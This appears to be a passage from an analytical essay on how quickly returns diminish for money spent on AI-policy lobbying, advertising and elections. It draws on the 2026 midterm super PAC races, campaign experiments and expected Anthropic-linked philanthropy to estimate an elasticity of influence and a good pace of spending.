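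Green-Lowe (2025) counted about 56 full-time advocates for safety groups. At an assumed $200,000 each, including overheads, they would cost roughly $11m a year. If all of the $130m were spent against them and r = 1, they would have an 8% chance of winning and an exponent of 0.92. If only a tenth of it were, the chance would be 46% and the exponent 0.54. Either way, the contest function makes their returns diminish much more slowly than Cook's 0.2 implies, unless r is well below 1.

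### The moratorium vote

The side with more money lost one of the largest fights over American AI policy so far. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. Much of the technology industry supported this moratorium, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

AI safety groups opposed the moratorium, but so did state attorneys general from both parties, several Republican governors and child-safety campaigners. The basic contest function leaves out such allies. Suppose that their support is worth as much as A dollars of lobbying. At r = 1, the chance of defeating the moratorium is then

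p = (x + A) / (x + A + y).

In an invented example, companies spend $50m, safety groups spend $5m, and the safety groups have allies whose support is worth $100m. The safety groups' side then has a 68% chance of winning. Without the safety groups' $5m, the chance would be 67%, so their money adds about one percentage point. Without allies, the same $5m would raise the chance from zero to 9%. Strong allies make victory more likely but reduce how much a funder's money adds to the chance of winning.

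The lopsided vote doesn't show how close the fight was. Shortly before it, Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew from a compromise to shorten the moratorium to five years. Once the deal collapsed, few senators had a reason to defend the original version. If one conversation helped persuade Blackburn to withdraw, its marginal return was very high, while lobbying most other senators that night would have achieved almost nothing.

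The moratorium's opponents also had the easier task of defending the status quo. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a similar coalition could pass a federal safety law.

### ControlAI's case for $50m a year

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour report in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that the group met and briefed 18 members of Congress, and briefed more than 90 congressional offices, in five months. It did this with one staff member until a second joined in the final month. In Canada, they write, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year.

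They estimate that $50m a year would give them about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban, and $500m about 30%. They describe these probabilities as "produced mostly by gut feeling", and the $50m figure could be anywhere from $30m to $80m.

The two estimates imply an exponent of 0.48. The first $50m raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points per $1m, and the next $450m raises it by 0.04 points per $1m. If the contest function applied with r = 1 and opponents never changed their spending, a 10% chance at $50m would rise to 53% at $500m. If opponents instead adjusted their spending to maximise their profit, it would rise to 32%, very close to ControlAI's figure.

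This is probably a coincidence, but an awkward one, because Miotti and colleagues argue that their campaign is not a tug-of-war. They reason that almost nobody wants to die, so a campaign about extinction should face less organised opposition than the fights over abortion or marijuana, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That may be true of the public, but an AI company can oppose a ban without favouring extinction, by arguing that the risk is small, that its own safety measures are adequate or that China would ignore the ban. A ban would also threaten much of these companies' value, so they would have a strong reason to respond if it became likely.

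Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. ControlAI's plan, by comparison, would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress.

The plan also depends on how later hires perform compared with the first. If ControlAI's first results are treated as one person's work, that person met 3.6 members of Congress a month. Eighteen advocates at that rate would need a little over eight months to meet all 535 members, but Miotti and colleagues say the team could do it in three to six. To do that, the later hires would each have to meet 1.4 to 2.8 times as many members a month as the first did.

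Lobbying may become more effective as a campaign grows, because new staff can use tested briefing materials and point to lawmakers who already support the campaign. ControlAI says that about half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support its campaign. Each public supporter makes it less risky for the next lawmaker to agree, which could produce increasing returns for a while.

However, the first 18 members were probably among the easiest to meet. The rest include members who are hostile, busy or bored by AI. If doubling the number of advocates brought only 1.6 times as many meetings, 18 advocates would meet about 26 new members a month, and reaching all of Congress would take nearly two years.

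Briefing offices is easier than meeting members. Even at the first employee's pace, 18 advocates could brief every office in under two months. After that, they would be briefing people who had already heard the argument. A second briefing might matter less than the first, or more if a bill were coming up for a vote. A funder could test this by paying for five advocates before paying for 18, and comparing how many new members each advocate meets and how many of those members later speak publicly.

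## Persuading the public and spending on elections

Members of Congress answer to voters, so a funder can also spend money to change what voters think about AI or whom they elect. Researchers have run many randomised experiments on this kind of spending, but most compare some advertising with none, so they measure average rather than marginal returns.

### What experiments on campaigns have found

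In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns' visits, calls, mail and ads, and added nine of their own. Each experiment randomly selected which voters the campaign would try to persuade. Their best estimate of the effect on vote choice in general elections is zero. Campaigns that contacted voters long before election day did change some minds, but the effect faded. Contact worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

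If the effect is zero at every budget, ε is undefined, because there is no influence for extra spending to increase. The marginal return is then also zero at every budget, so it does not diminish.

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. Participants watched either a campaign ad or an unrelated commercial, then answered a survey. The average ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The effect hardly varied with the message, the viewer's party or the stage of the campaign.

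That lack of variation is evidence about ε, because a funder who can't find ads or audiences much better than average loses little by moving on to the next ones. Returns should therefore stay nearly constant until the funder runs out of new people to reach.

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal et al., 2023) studied an $8.9m programme that showed people hundreds of ads each over eight months of the 2020 campaign. Average turnout didn't change, but turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by about 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The study measured turnout, whereas Coppock and colleagues measured voting intentions, but effects this small after hundreds of ads are hard to reconcile with constant returns to repeating ads to the same people.

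Larger campaigns do have one advantage, because they can spread the fixed cost of testing ads over a larger budget. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt et al., 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which campaigns had tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. Some ads worked noticeably better than others, and theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which, so campaigns have to test their ads to find out. If a $50,000 test makes ads 20% more effective, it is worth running only when the total budget, including the test, is above $300,000.

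The effect of spending also depends on its timing. In Kalla and Broockman's experiments, early persuasion faded, but the same kinds of contact usually stopped working close to election day, so spending late doesn't solve the problem. Giachini, Ciambezi and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Lobbying Landscape*, simulated lobbyists with fixed budgets who send messages into a social network. Spending late worked better when lobbyists had a strong direct effect, and spending early worked better when people mostly influenced each other. The simulation included no real voters, so it only suggests when a funder might want to start early.

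### Why an advertising elasticity of 0.01 is not an ε of 0.01

The most direct evidence on elasticities comes from commercial advertising. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) uses differences in advertising between neighbouring television markets to study 288 consumer brands. For the median brand, 10% more advertising raised sales by about 0.1%, an elasticity of about 0.01.

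But most of those sales would have happened without any ads, and ε concerns only what the spending adds. Suppose ads produce 2% of a brand's sales. A 0.1% increase in total sales is then a 5% increase in the sales that ads produce, so ε is 0.5. If ads produce 5% of sales, ε is 0.2. Anyone who measures a campaign by the share of the public that supports AI regulation needs to make the same correction, because most supporters would hold that view anyway.

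Shapiro and colleagues also found that the last dollar of advertising lost money for more than 80% of brands, while the whole advertising budget paid for itself for about a third. For at least one brand in eight, therefore, advertising was profitable overall even though the last dollar lost money. This pattern is consistent with diminishing returns, though the study's main model partly assumes them by using the logarithm of advertising.

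### The price of attention to AI safety videos

A funder who wants to change what people think about AI can also pay for videos. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, estimated how much viewing time various channels produce per dollar. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment.

The last three factors are judgements about how much the viewers matter, how well the video conveys its message, and how closely that message matches the funder's. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl ad and paid YouTube promotion of an existing video each buy about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

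The channels' cost-effectiveness varies widely. One reader recalculated the results as plain views per dollar and got 1 for the debate show Doom Debates, 5 to 36 for most channels, and 217 for Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips. Some of this variation is error. Trazzi pointed out that the viewing time for his clips was too low by a factor of about ten. Robert Miles, probably the field's best-known video maker, calculated that the estimate had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15, because it overstated his funding and left out his videos for another channel.

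These figures are all averages, as Abramovitch acknowledges. The marginal return depends on what a channel does with more money. If it can only buy promotion, which yields 8 minutes per dollar, and its average is 150 to 300, then ε is between 0.03 and 0.05. If it can hire someone to make another equally good video, ε is close to 1.

Comparing channels of different sizes doesn't settle how quickly returns diminish. Rational Animations, an animation studio, spent about $4.4m and got 5 views per dollar. AI in Context spent $126,000 on a single video and got 36 views per dollar. If both points lie on one curve, 35 times the money buys about five times the views, an exponent of 0.44. But this compares Rational Animations' whole library with a single hit, and a member of the AI in Context team expected its later videos to do less well.

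New channels are even riskier. Mox, a workspace that planned a fellowship for twenty new video makers, supported the plan by citing about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. That figure comes from channels that already had an audience, and some of the twenty fellows will not find one.

Viewing time also doesn't measure what people do after watching. Trazzi commented that a video by the channel Siliconversations urging viewers to email their representatives led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, and that a collaboration with the much larger Rational Animations led to fewer emails. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which mostly works through newspapers and magazines, commented that it surveys its audience instead and that, on average, 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and the change persisted. That is far above the 0.7 points for campaign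 ads, but people have usually thought less about AI risk than about which party they support.

Under this unit, a person's hundredth minute counts as much as the first. A reader objected that 100 million people watching for two minutes might be worth more than 4 million watching for an hour, although the second audience supplies 20% more minutes. Abramovitch replied that he would prefer the hour-long audience only if it had 5 or 6 million viewers. His answer implies that a viewer's value is proportional to minutes watched raised to a power between 0.83 and 0.88. If value is instead proportional to the logarithm of one plus the minutes watched, the two-minute audience is worth almost seven times as much as the original hour-long one. The ranking of short clips and podcasts therefore depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra minutes declines, which nobody has measured.

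### Two networks of AI money

Spending was much higher in the 2026 midterm elections. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, spent money from people and companies in the AI industry.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100m. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), it wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Anthropic backs its rival, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. HR NEWS (2026) reports that two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded Public First.

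Few of the ads mentioned AI. The Los Angeles Times (2026) describes one that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies and another that quoted Donald Trump's praise of a Utah Republican. The networks were mostly paying to change who sits in Congress, not what the public thinks of AI.

### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report safety incidents. When he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target. It spent just over $8m against him, and Public First spent about $15m for him. In June he lost the Democratic primary to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, with roughly 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%.

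Outside groups spent about $17m for Bores and $18m against him or for Lasher, which is close to an even match in the contest function. Public First's loss, despite outspending its rival almost two to one, therefore doesn't necessarily show that money did little. HR NEWS reports that a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10m on Lasher, and that the governor and the retiring congressman endorsed him. Another group, Dream NYC, had spent $1.7m on Bores, according to the Los Angeles Times.

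Nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the $8m. The spending may have caused Bores to lose, but it may also have helped him by letting him run as an opponent of the AI industry, as many observers told Sledge for *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

The last few million dollars probably had less effect than the first few million. If 100,000 people voted, the two AI networks spent about $230 per voter. Abramovitch and Chen use a price of $0.03 for a 15-second YouTube view, at which $230 would buy more than 7,000 views. Much of the money went to television and mail, which cost more, but few voters can have learned anything from the final leaflet. Leading the Future could instead have spent its $8m on sixteen campaigns of $500,000 each in other districts.

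The change of candidate may matter little for legislation, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety.

### How much the networks spent

Published totals range from about $50m to almost $120m, mostly because they count different things. Sledge counted the two main networks' spending on primaries. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports a CNBC analysis that used Federal Election Commission filings up to 20 October and included other AI groups. Stan cites Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. NDTV Profit reports Bloomberg's totals, of which the Public First total is the group's own figure.

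| Count | What it covers | For lighter rules | For stricter rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | Two networks, primaries only | – | – | $50.7m |
| CNBC, in UA.News | AI groups, federal candidates, to 20 October | $34m | $39m | $78.5m |
| Tech Influence Watch, in Stan | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | – | – | $79m |
| Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit | Two networks, whole cycle | At least $54m | More than $63m | More than $117m |

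The second and third rows nearly agree, so $79m is a reasonable figure for spending on federal candidates. But CNBC's figures for the two camps add up to only $73m, which leaves $5.5m unexplained.

Bloomberg's totals are much higher. For Leading the Future alone, UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives $27.4m for the primaries, and Stan gives about $10m for the general election. The sum is roughly $37m, which is $17m less than Bloomberg's minimum. Ads for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida, account for more than $2m of the gap, because federal counts leave out state races. Staff costs and the network's non-profit arm, which runs issue ads, may account for much of the rest.

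The gap for Public First is at least $24m. The group may also be counting its non-profit's issue ads, since Anthropic gave that non-profit millions of dollars on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

Adding up each committee's payments would overstate total spending. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future transferred $20m to its two affiliates, and including both the transfer and the ads it paid for would count the same money twice.

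### Why the win rates do not give a returns curve

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates. When Bloomberg published its count, 41 had won and two races were still undecided, which puts the success rate between 85% and 90%. Public First backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 won, a success rate of 59%.

By Bloomberg's totals, Public First spent 17% more than Leading the Future and won a quarter as many seats. Fitting a constant-elasticity curve to those two points gives an ε of about −9. The two groups differed mainly in whom they backed. Leading the Future gave to plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI.

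Of the candidates that one cryptocurrency group endorsed in 2024, 82% already had at least a 75% chance of winning. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which buys goodwill and raises the group's win rate. If the group had backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had an even chance, it could have expected 42 wins even if its money achieved nothing.

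Large sums tend to go to close races, which distorts the record in the opposite direction. White's *Election results* tracks crypto and AI money together. In primaries for 88 seats, the spenders got the result they wanted in 80, or 91%. But 28% of the dollars went to the losing side, because spending in those races was much higher than average. An analyst who plotted wins against dollars could easily conclude that spending more makes a side more likely to lose.

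The table shows six races that drew AI money.

| Race | For lighter rules | For stricter rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8m against Bores | $15m for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $1.5m for Aaron Flint (R), including the primary | Over $1m against Flint | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
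| Florida 25th | $310,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), in the primary | $1.6m to help Scott Singer (R), in the primary | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th | – | $1.6m for Manny Rutinel (D) or against his opponent | Rutinel won |

The side that spent more lost four of the six races. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won all five general elections in the table, in a year when they took control of Congress. Anyone could have predicted those five results from party alone. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that South Carolina had voted for Trump by 18 points in 2024. A swing large enough to defeat a Republican there would hide any effect of the size found in the advertising experiments.

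Flint's campaign also shows that a primary win can be misleading. Fox News reported that Leading the Future was choosing contested primaries in reliably Republican districts, where the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. Flint won his primary by 30 points after $877,000 of help, but he also had Trump's endorsement and might have won easily without the money. He then lost the general election.

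There are also far too few close races to average out luck. Suppose a network's support raises a candidate's chance of winning a close race from 50% to 60%. Even if the network chose whom to support at random, a reliable test of that effect would need almost 800 close races, but the House has only 435 seats. White's tracker lists 16 competitive general-election races with crypto or AI money in 2026, and nobody assigned that money at random.

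The networks' spending choices are a little more informative. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. UA.News reports that Leading the Future thought primaries were better for building name recognition and shaping candidates' views on AI. Kalla and Broockman's findings support that choice, although the group also had reason to keep a low profile as AI became less popular.

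### Deterrence, goodwill and backlash

A super PAC can influence legislators without changing who wins. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who argued that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into not "sticking their necks out on AI safety". If the attack on Bores made each of 200 state legislators two percentage points less likely to sponsor an AI bill, it prevented about four bills, an effect that would not appear in election results.

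Spending to deter legislators may also have diminishing returns, because the first expensive defeat shows them that the threat is real and a second adds less. Unspent money also deters them, since they can't be sure who the next target will be. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20m left and says it will spend again in 2028, so counting only what it spent could miss part of its influence.

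Supporting a candidate may buy goodwill, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. After Leading the Future spent over $2m on ads for Donalds, he supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Even so, a little goodwill can be worth more to the side that wants no new law, because a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it.

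For Public First, which candidates win may matter more than how many, because a member who can draft a bill and persuade colleagues is probably as valuable as several who only vote for it. Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major state AI laws in Colorado and California, are both going to the House.

Election spending can also provoke a backlash. Brockman withdrew a planned $25m gift to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, NDTV Profit reports. If the campaign caused the withdrawal, the group lost three times what it had spent on the race. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. Bores now calls an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign".

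It is hard to say how much of the public's anger the spending caused. People had other reasons to be angry, such as data centres and the threat to their jobs, and by election day two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than pro-AI money. That helps safety groups, but it means part of the shift in opinion they are paying for is happening without them. Their spending also carries some risk of angering voters, since much of the money comes from an AI company.

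### A test that could measure the marginal return

To measure ε, a funder would have to vary spending at random. Gerber and colleagues came close to this in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), working with the Texas governor's campaign to randomize when each media market started seeing his television ads and how many it got. The ads had a strong effect on voting intentions, but it soon wore off. A funder therefore shouldn't apply to public opinion Cook's guess that influence over AI developers takes almost three years to fall by half.

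A similar test for AI could divide towns into three groups that get $0, $1, and $2 of ads per voter. If support for a safety law rises by 1 point in the $1 group and 1.4 points in the $2 group, ε is 0.49.

Diminishing returns are hard to measure precisely. About 80,000 survey answers would be enough to detect the first rise of 1 point, but showing that the second dollar does less than the first would take around a million. Surveying the same people before and after the ads would reduce the number needed considerably, but differences between towns would raise it again. This may be why far more studies test whether ads work than measure how quickly their returns fall.

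The test would be cheaper if it measured something that almost never happens without the campaign. Few people write to their representative about AI unless someone asks them to, so a funder could vary the promotion budget for a video like the one by Siliconversations across towns and count the emails from each. This would give a value of ε for emails, but the funder would still need to know how much the five-hundredth email influences a legislator compared with the first.

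Super PACs could do something similar. A network that has found thirty comparable primaries and can afford twenty campaigns could randomly assign ten races to get nothing, ten to get $250,000 and ten to get $500,000. It would learn more from the candidates' vote shares than from who won, and it could check two years later which of the members it helped had supported its bills. Thirty races would give only a rough answer, but the network could add more in each election.

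Opponents might not notice a small test, so the test would measure the returns to spending before they respond. If a network then spent ten times as much, it would probably attract a rival's money, as each side did in Manhattan, so it should expect less from each dollar than the test had shown.

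## Growing budgets and the capacity to use them

Most evidence on influence spending compares budgets in different years, and between those years organisations in the field hire staff, make contacts and gain opponents. A randomised test keeps these changes from distorting the comparison because it compares different budgets at the same time.

### Moving along the curve and shifting it

When funders spend more and nothing else changes, the field moves along a fixed returns curve, and ε describes how quickly the gains shrink. The curve shifts up when the field gets better at using money and down when rivals make influence harder to get.

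To include both effects, write N for the field's capacity, meaning its experienced staff, managers, grant-makers and promising projects. Suppose that influence is proportional to

N^(1−ε) × X^ε.

If money and capacity both triple, influence triples, because the field has three times as many teams, each with the same budget as before. The marginal return depends only on X/N, the money per unit of capacity.

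Suppose that ε is 0.2 and a field gets 100 units of influence from spending $50m in its first year. In its second year, it spends $150m.

| Second year | Influence | Marginal return per $1m | Exponent inferred from the two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity stays the same | 125 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| Capacity doubles | 217 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
| Capacity triples | 300 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Capacity stays the same and rivals cut influence by 40% | 75 | 0.10 | −0.27 |

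If capacity triples along with spending, the marginal return stays at its first-year value of 0.40. An evaluator who saw only the budgets and results would conclude that returns are constant, although the true exponent is 0.2 in every row. A longer record wouldn't correct this error if capacity kept growing along with the budget.

To estimate ε from history, an evaluator needs a year in which funding changed while capacity stayed the same. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 came close to providing one. FTX's Future Fund had awarded roughly $150m to $200m, according to a comment on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, and its funding then stopped much faster than the field could gain or lose experienced people. But the fraud also damaged the reputation of effective altruism and left some charities repaying grants, so any later loss of influence had causes besides the missing money.

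### Expected and unexpected money

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in 2021 that a large increase in funding does not necessarily lower marginal returns for donors who care about the long-term future. Such donors care more about how much people will ever spend on a problem than about how much they spend this year. The expected total already includes any funding that everyone anticipates, so the value of an additional dollar changes only when funding turns out higher or lower than expected.

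Suppose that five projects cost $100m each and are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units. Funders expect to have $300m over three years, which will pay for the best three. An extra dollar then goes towards the fourth project, whether it arrives in the first year or the third. The $200m that funders have spent by the third year makes no difference, because they had already planned to spend it. If a new donor unexpectedly promises $100m, that money will pay for the fourth project. An extra dollar then goes towards the fifth, so its value halves as soon as the promise is made.

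Todd thought the standard for grants aimed at the long-term future had fallen only slightly over several years of rapid growth. Funders had begun to pay for things like PhD programmes, which he considered somewhat less effective than core organisations. He also expected a young field to keep finding new opportunities, which would raise the returns at any given level of spending.

Returns can still fall steeply within a year. Suppose the field's grant-makers can properly assess $100m of projects a year. If they have to spend another $50m this year, it will go to projects they haven't properly assessed and may do half as much good per dollar. Todd himself estimated that the effective altruism community was donating only about 1% of its capital a year, mainly because grant-making and research had not grown as fast as the available funds.

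These two views are compatible if the extra $50m can wait for a year when grant-makers have time. They conflict if advanced AI may arrive soon, because waiting would then make the money less useful. In that case, the relevant limit is how many good projects the field can start in the next few years, rather than how many it will ever have.

A surge of money can also make good projects harder to recognise. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes a warning from April 2022 that people with no interest in the cause were applying for grants because they had heard the money was easy to get. One of its examples was the Atlas Fellowship, which offered $50,000 scholarships with no strings attached. If ninety opportunists apply alongside ten sincere applicants, a grant-maker needs more time to make the same ten grants. One commenter suggests asking applicants to show useful work they have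 already done on the problem, which would put more of the burden on them.

### The money expected from Anthropic

Anthropic's shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November 2026 (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). At that price, the company is worth about $1.6tn, including shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. Existing shares alone are worth about $1.2tn, based on the figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

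| Source of money | Value at $87.64 a share | When it could reach charities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | Anthropic has not announced a timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees, with the company's match | About $70bn | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | About $118bn | Mostly up to a year after the listing |

The three total about $262bn. The estimate for employees comes from TechCrunch, and the other values follow from the number of shares in the fund and the Associated Press's valuation of the founders' pledge.

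Much of this money may never arrive. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and Anthropic describes them in its listing documents as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The share price moved by more than $30 in the first three days of trading. Employees can put pledged shares into donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants later and have no yearly payout requirement.

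Very little of the money has reached a working charity so far. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into the Public Benefit Fund, but it owns the fund outright. It separately promised $50m to non-profits in the San Francisco area, but Canelakes lists named recipients for only the first $500,000. It has also committed $200m to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150m to a fellowship that places early-career workers at non-profits. The clearest example of influence spending is the $40m that Anthropic gave in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That money came from the company rather than from staff donations.

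Current spending on AI safety and policy is harder to estimate. Cook and Corlouer report that Open Philanthropy spent $80m on AI risk in 2021, and that the Future Fund granted about $31m in its first year or so. Their historical totals and guessed growth rates imply that combined spending on research and influence was about $90m in 2022. At the same growth rates, it would reach about $290m in 2026, including about $190m for influence. This extrapolation ignores the collapse of FTX and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The influence figure is still plausible, because Public First alone reports spending more than $63m over one election cycle.

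Not all of the Anthropic money will go to AI. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that charities for global health and animal welfare are preparing for a share of it, and that at least one co-founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children. Cook and Corlouer assumed in 2022 that about 15% of effective altruist money was for AI risk. The same share of $262bn would be about $39bn. If donors spent 5% of that each year, the field's annual budget would be about $2bn, or seven times the 2026 estimate.

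If capacity stayed the same, a sevenfold increase in spending would cut the marginal return to 21% of its current level at ε = 0.2 and to 38% at ε = 0.5. If capacity also grew sevenfold, the marginal return would not fall.

Todd's argument implies that part of the fall in the value of the next dollar has already happened. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at $37.8bn, based on a company valuation of $380bn. By late October the pledge was worth nearly $80bn at the latest private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) and $112bn at the listing price. If returns are logarithmic and the pledge were the field's only money, a threefold rise would cut the value of the next dollar by two-thirds before anyone spent anything. The rise was less of a surprise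 to anyone who had expected Anthropic to grow.

Coefficient Giving has already responded in this way to money it expects, though in global health. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1bn, partly because it expected "considerably more future funding" for such work.

### Giving early and building capacity

Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, argued in December 2025 that donors should give before the Anthropic money arrives. If the same charities will receive much more money next year, a dollar does more good now. In the example with unchanged capacity and ε = 0.2, a donor who waited until the budget had grown sevenfold would need almost five times as much money to do the same amount of good.

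That is an extreme case, because spending won't rise sevenfold overnight. The advantage of giving early also depends on what the donor pays for. If a report could wait until next year and Anthropic's donors would then pay for it, an early donor only brings it forward by a year. A new organisation gains more from an early grant, because it needs time as well as money to train staff and build a record that the larger donors can judge when they arrive.

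The formula for capacity gives a rough idea of what such preparation is worth. At ε = 0.2, a 10% rise in capacity increases influence by about 8%. Achieving the same gain with money alone would require a 46% larger budget, or more than $900m a year on top of $2bn. At ε = 0.5, matching the effect of a 10% rise in capacity would require only 10% more money, or $200m a year. The more steeply returns diminish, the stronger the case for hiring grant-makers and training managers before spending the rest.

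The formula overestimates the returns to lobbying, because twice as many good teams would still have the same number of legislators to lobby. Some capacity also takes years to build, as the shortage of mentors for new researchers suggests.

GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has prepared for more funding by investing this year in a supply chain for many more of the mobile phones its recipients need. For AI policy, the equivalent might be hiring a finance director or writing a training course for new lobbyists, neither of which will attract much attention from donors. Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving has also urged organisations to prepare for closer press attention and to invest in "high-integrity conduct" before the money comes.

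Expanding before donations arrive is risky for a charity because they may never come. FTX's collapse hurt groups that had relied on promised grants. Kaufman thinks a fall in Anthropic's value would do less damage in one respect, because nobody would claw back donations from shares that employees had earned legitimately. But a charity that had already hired staff would still have to lay them off. A small donor can reduce this risk by guaranteeing a new team's salaries for two years.

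Some commenters on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* wish charities had saved more in 2022. One donor replies that he would be furious to learn a charity was investing his gift instead of using it, since he could have invested it himself. A charity that wants to hold large reserves should say so when it raises the money.

### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

Many of the expected donors work for a company that AI policy groups may need to criticise, and most of their wealth will remain in its shares, so they have a reason to avoid funding a campaign to halt AI development. According to Transformer, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests.

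The influence can spread without any donor asking for it. A comment on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggests that people may stop arguing for a pause because they don't want to annoy future donors. Grant-makers may also stop recommending such campaigns to their other clients, since any money those clients give frees up money elsewhere. The same comment warns that the public could come to see groups funded by Anthropic's staff as a lobbying arm for the company's shareholders. A lobbying group seen that way would have less influence at any given level of spending, because legislators would trust its briefings less.

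The conflict of interest is most serious for organisations that check AI companies' safety claims. Anthropic's safety policy recommends independent reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the policy's revision, has noted that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might review it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the companies. Several other safety groups have no published policy on gifts from AI companies' staff.

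One possible remedy is for groups to publish and cap the share of their budget that comes from people with a stake in AI companies. Donors can also make long grants that they can't cancel when they dislike a report. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but the non-profit may now have its own conflict of interest.

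These ties also affect what an independent donor should fund. Suppose evaluators and pause campaigners each receive $20m a year and have the same logarithmic returns curve. If Anthropic's donors raise the evaluators' budget to $200m and give the campaigners nothing, the next dollar does ten times as much good if it goes to the campaigners. A donor who thinks a pause would be harmful will reject the assumption that the curves are the same. But the same reasoning applies to strict evaluators such as METR, which can't take much of the new money and will still need donors without ties to the industry.

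### How fast to spend

A low ε favours spreading money over many years, but how far to spread it also depends on the cost of waiting. Suppose that unspent money earns 8.5% a year, Cook's long-run guess, and that each year of delay reduces the value of new influence by a fraction d. A funder then does best if each year's budget is

((1 − d) × 1.085)^(1/(1−ε))

times the previous year's. The table shows the share of its capital that the funder should spend in the first year.

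| Value lost per year of delay | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 2% | Keep saving |
| 10% | 11% | 12% | 18% |
| 20% | 23% | 31% | 55% |

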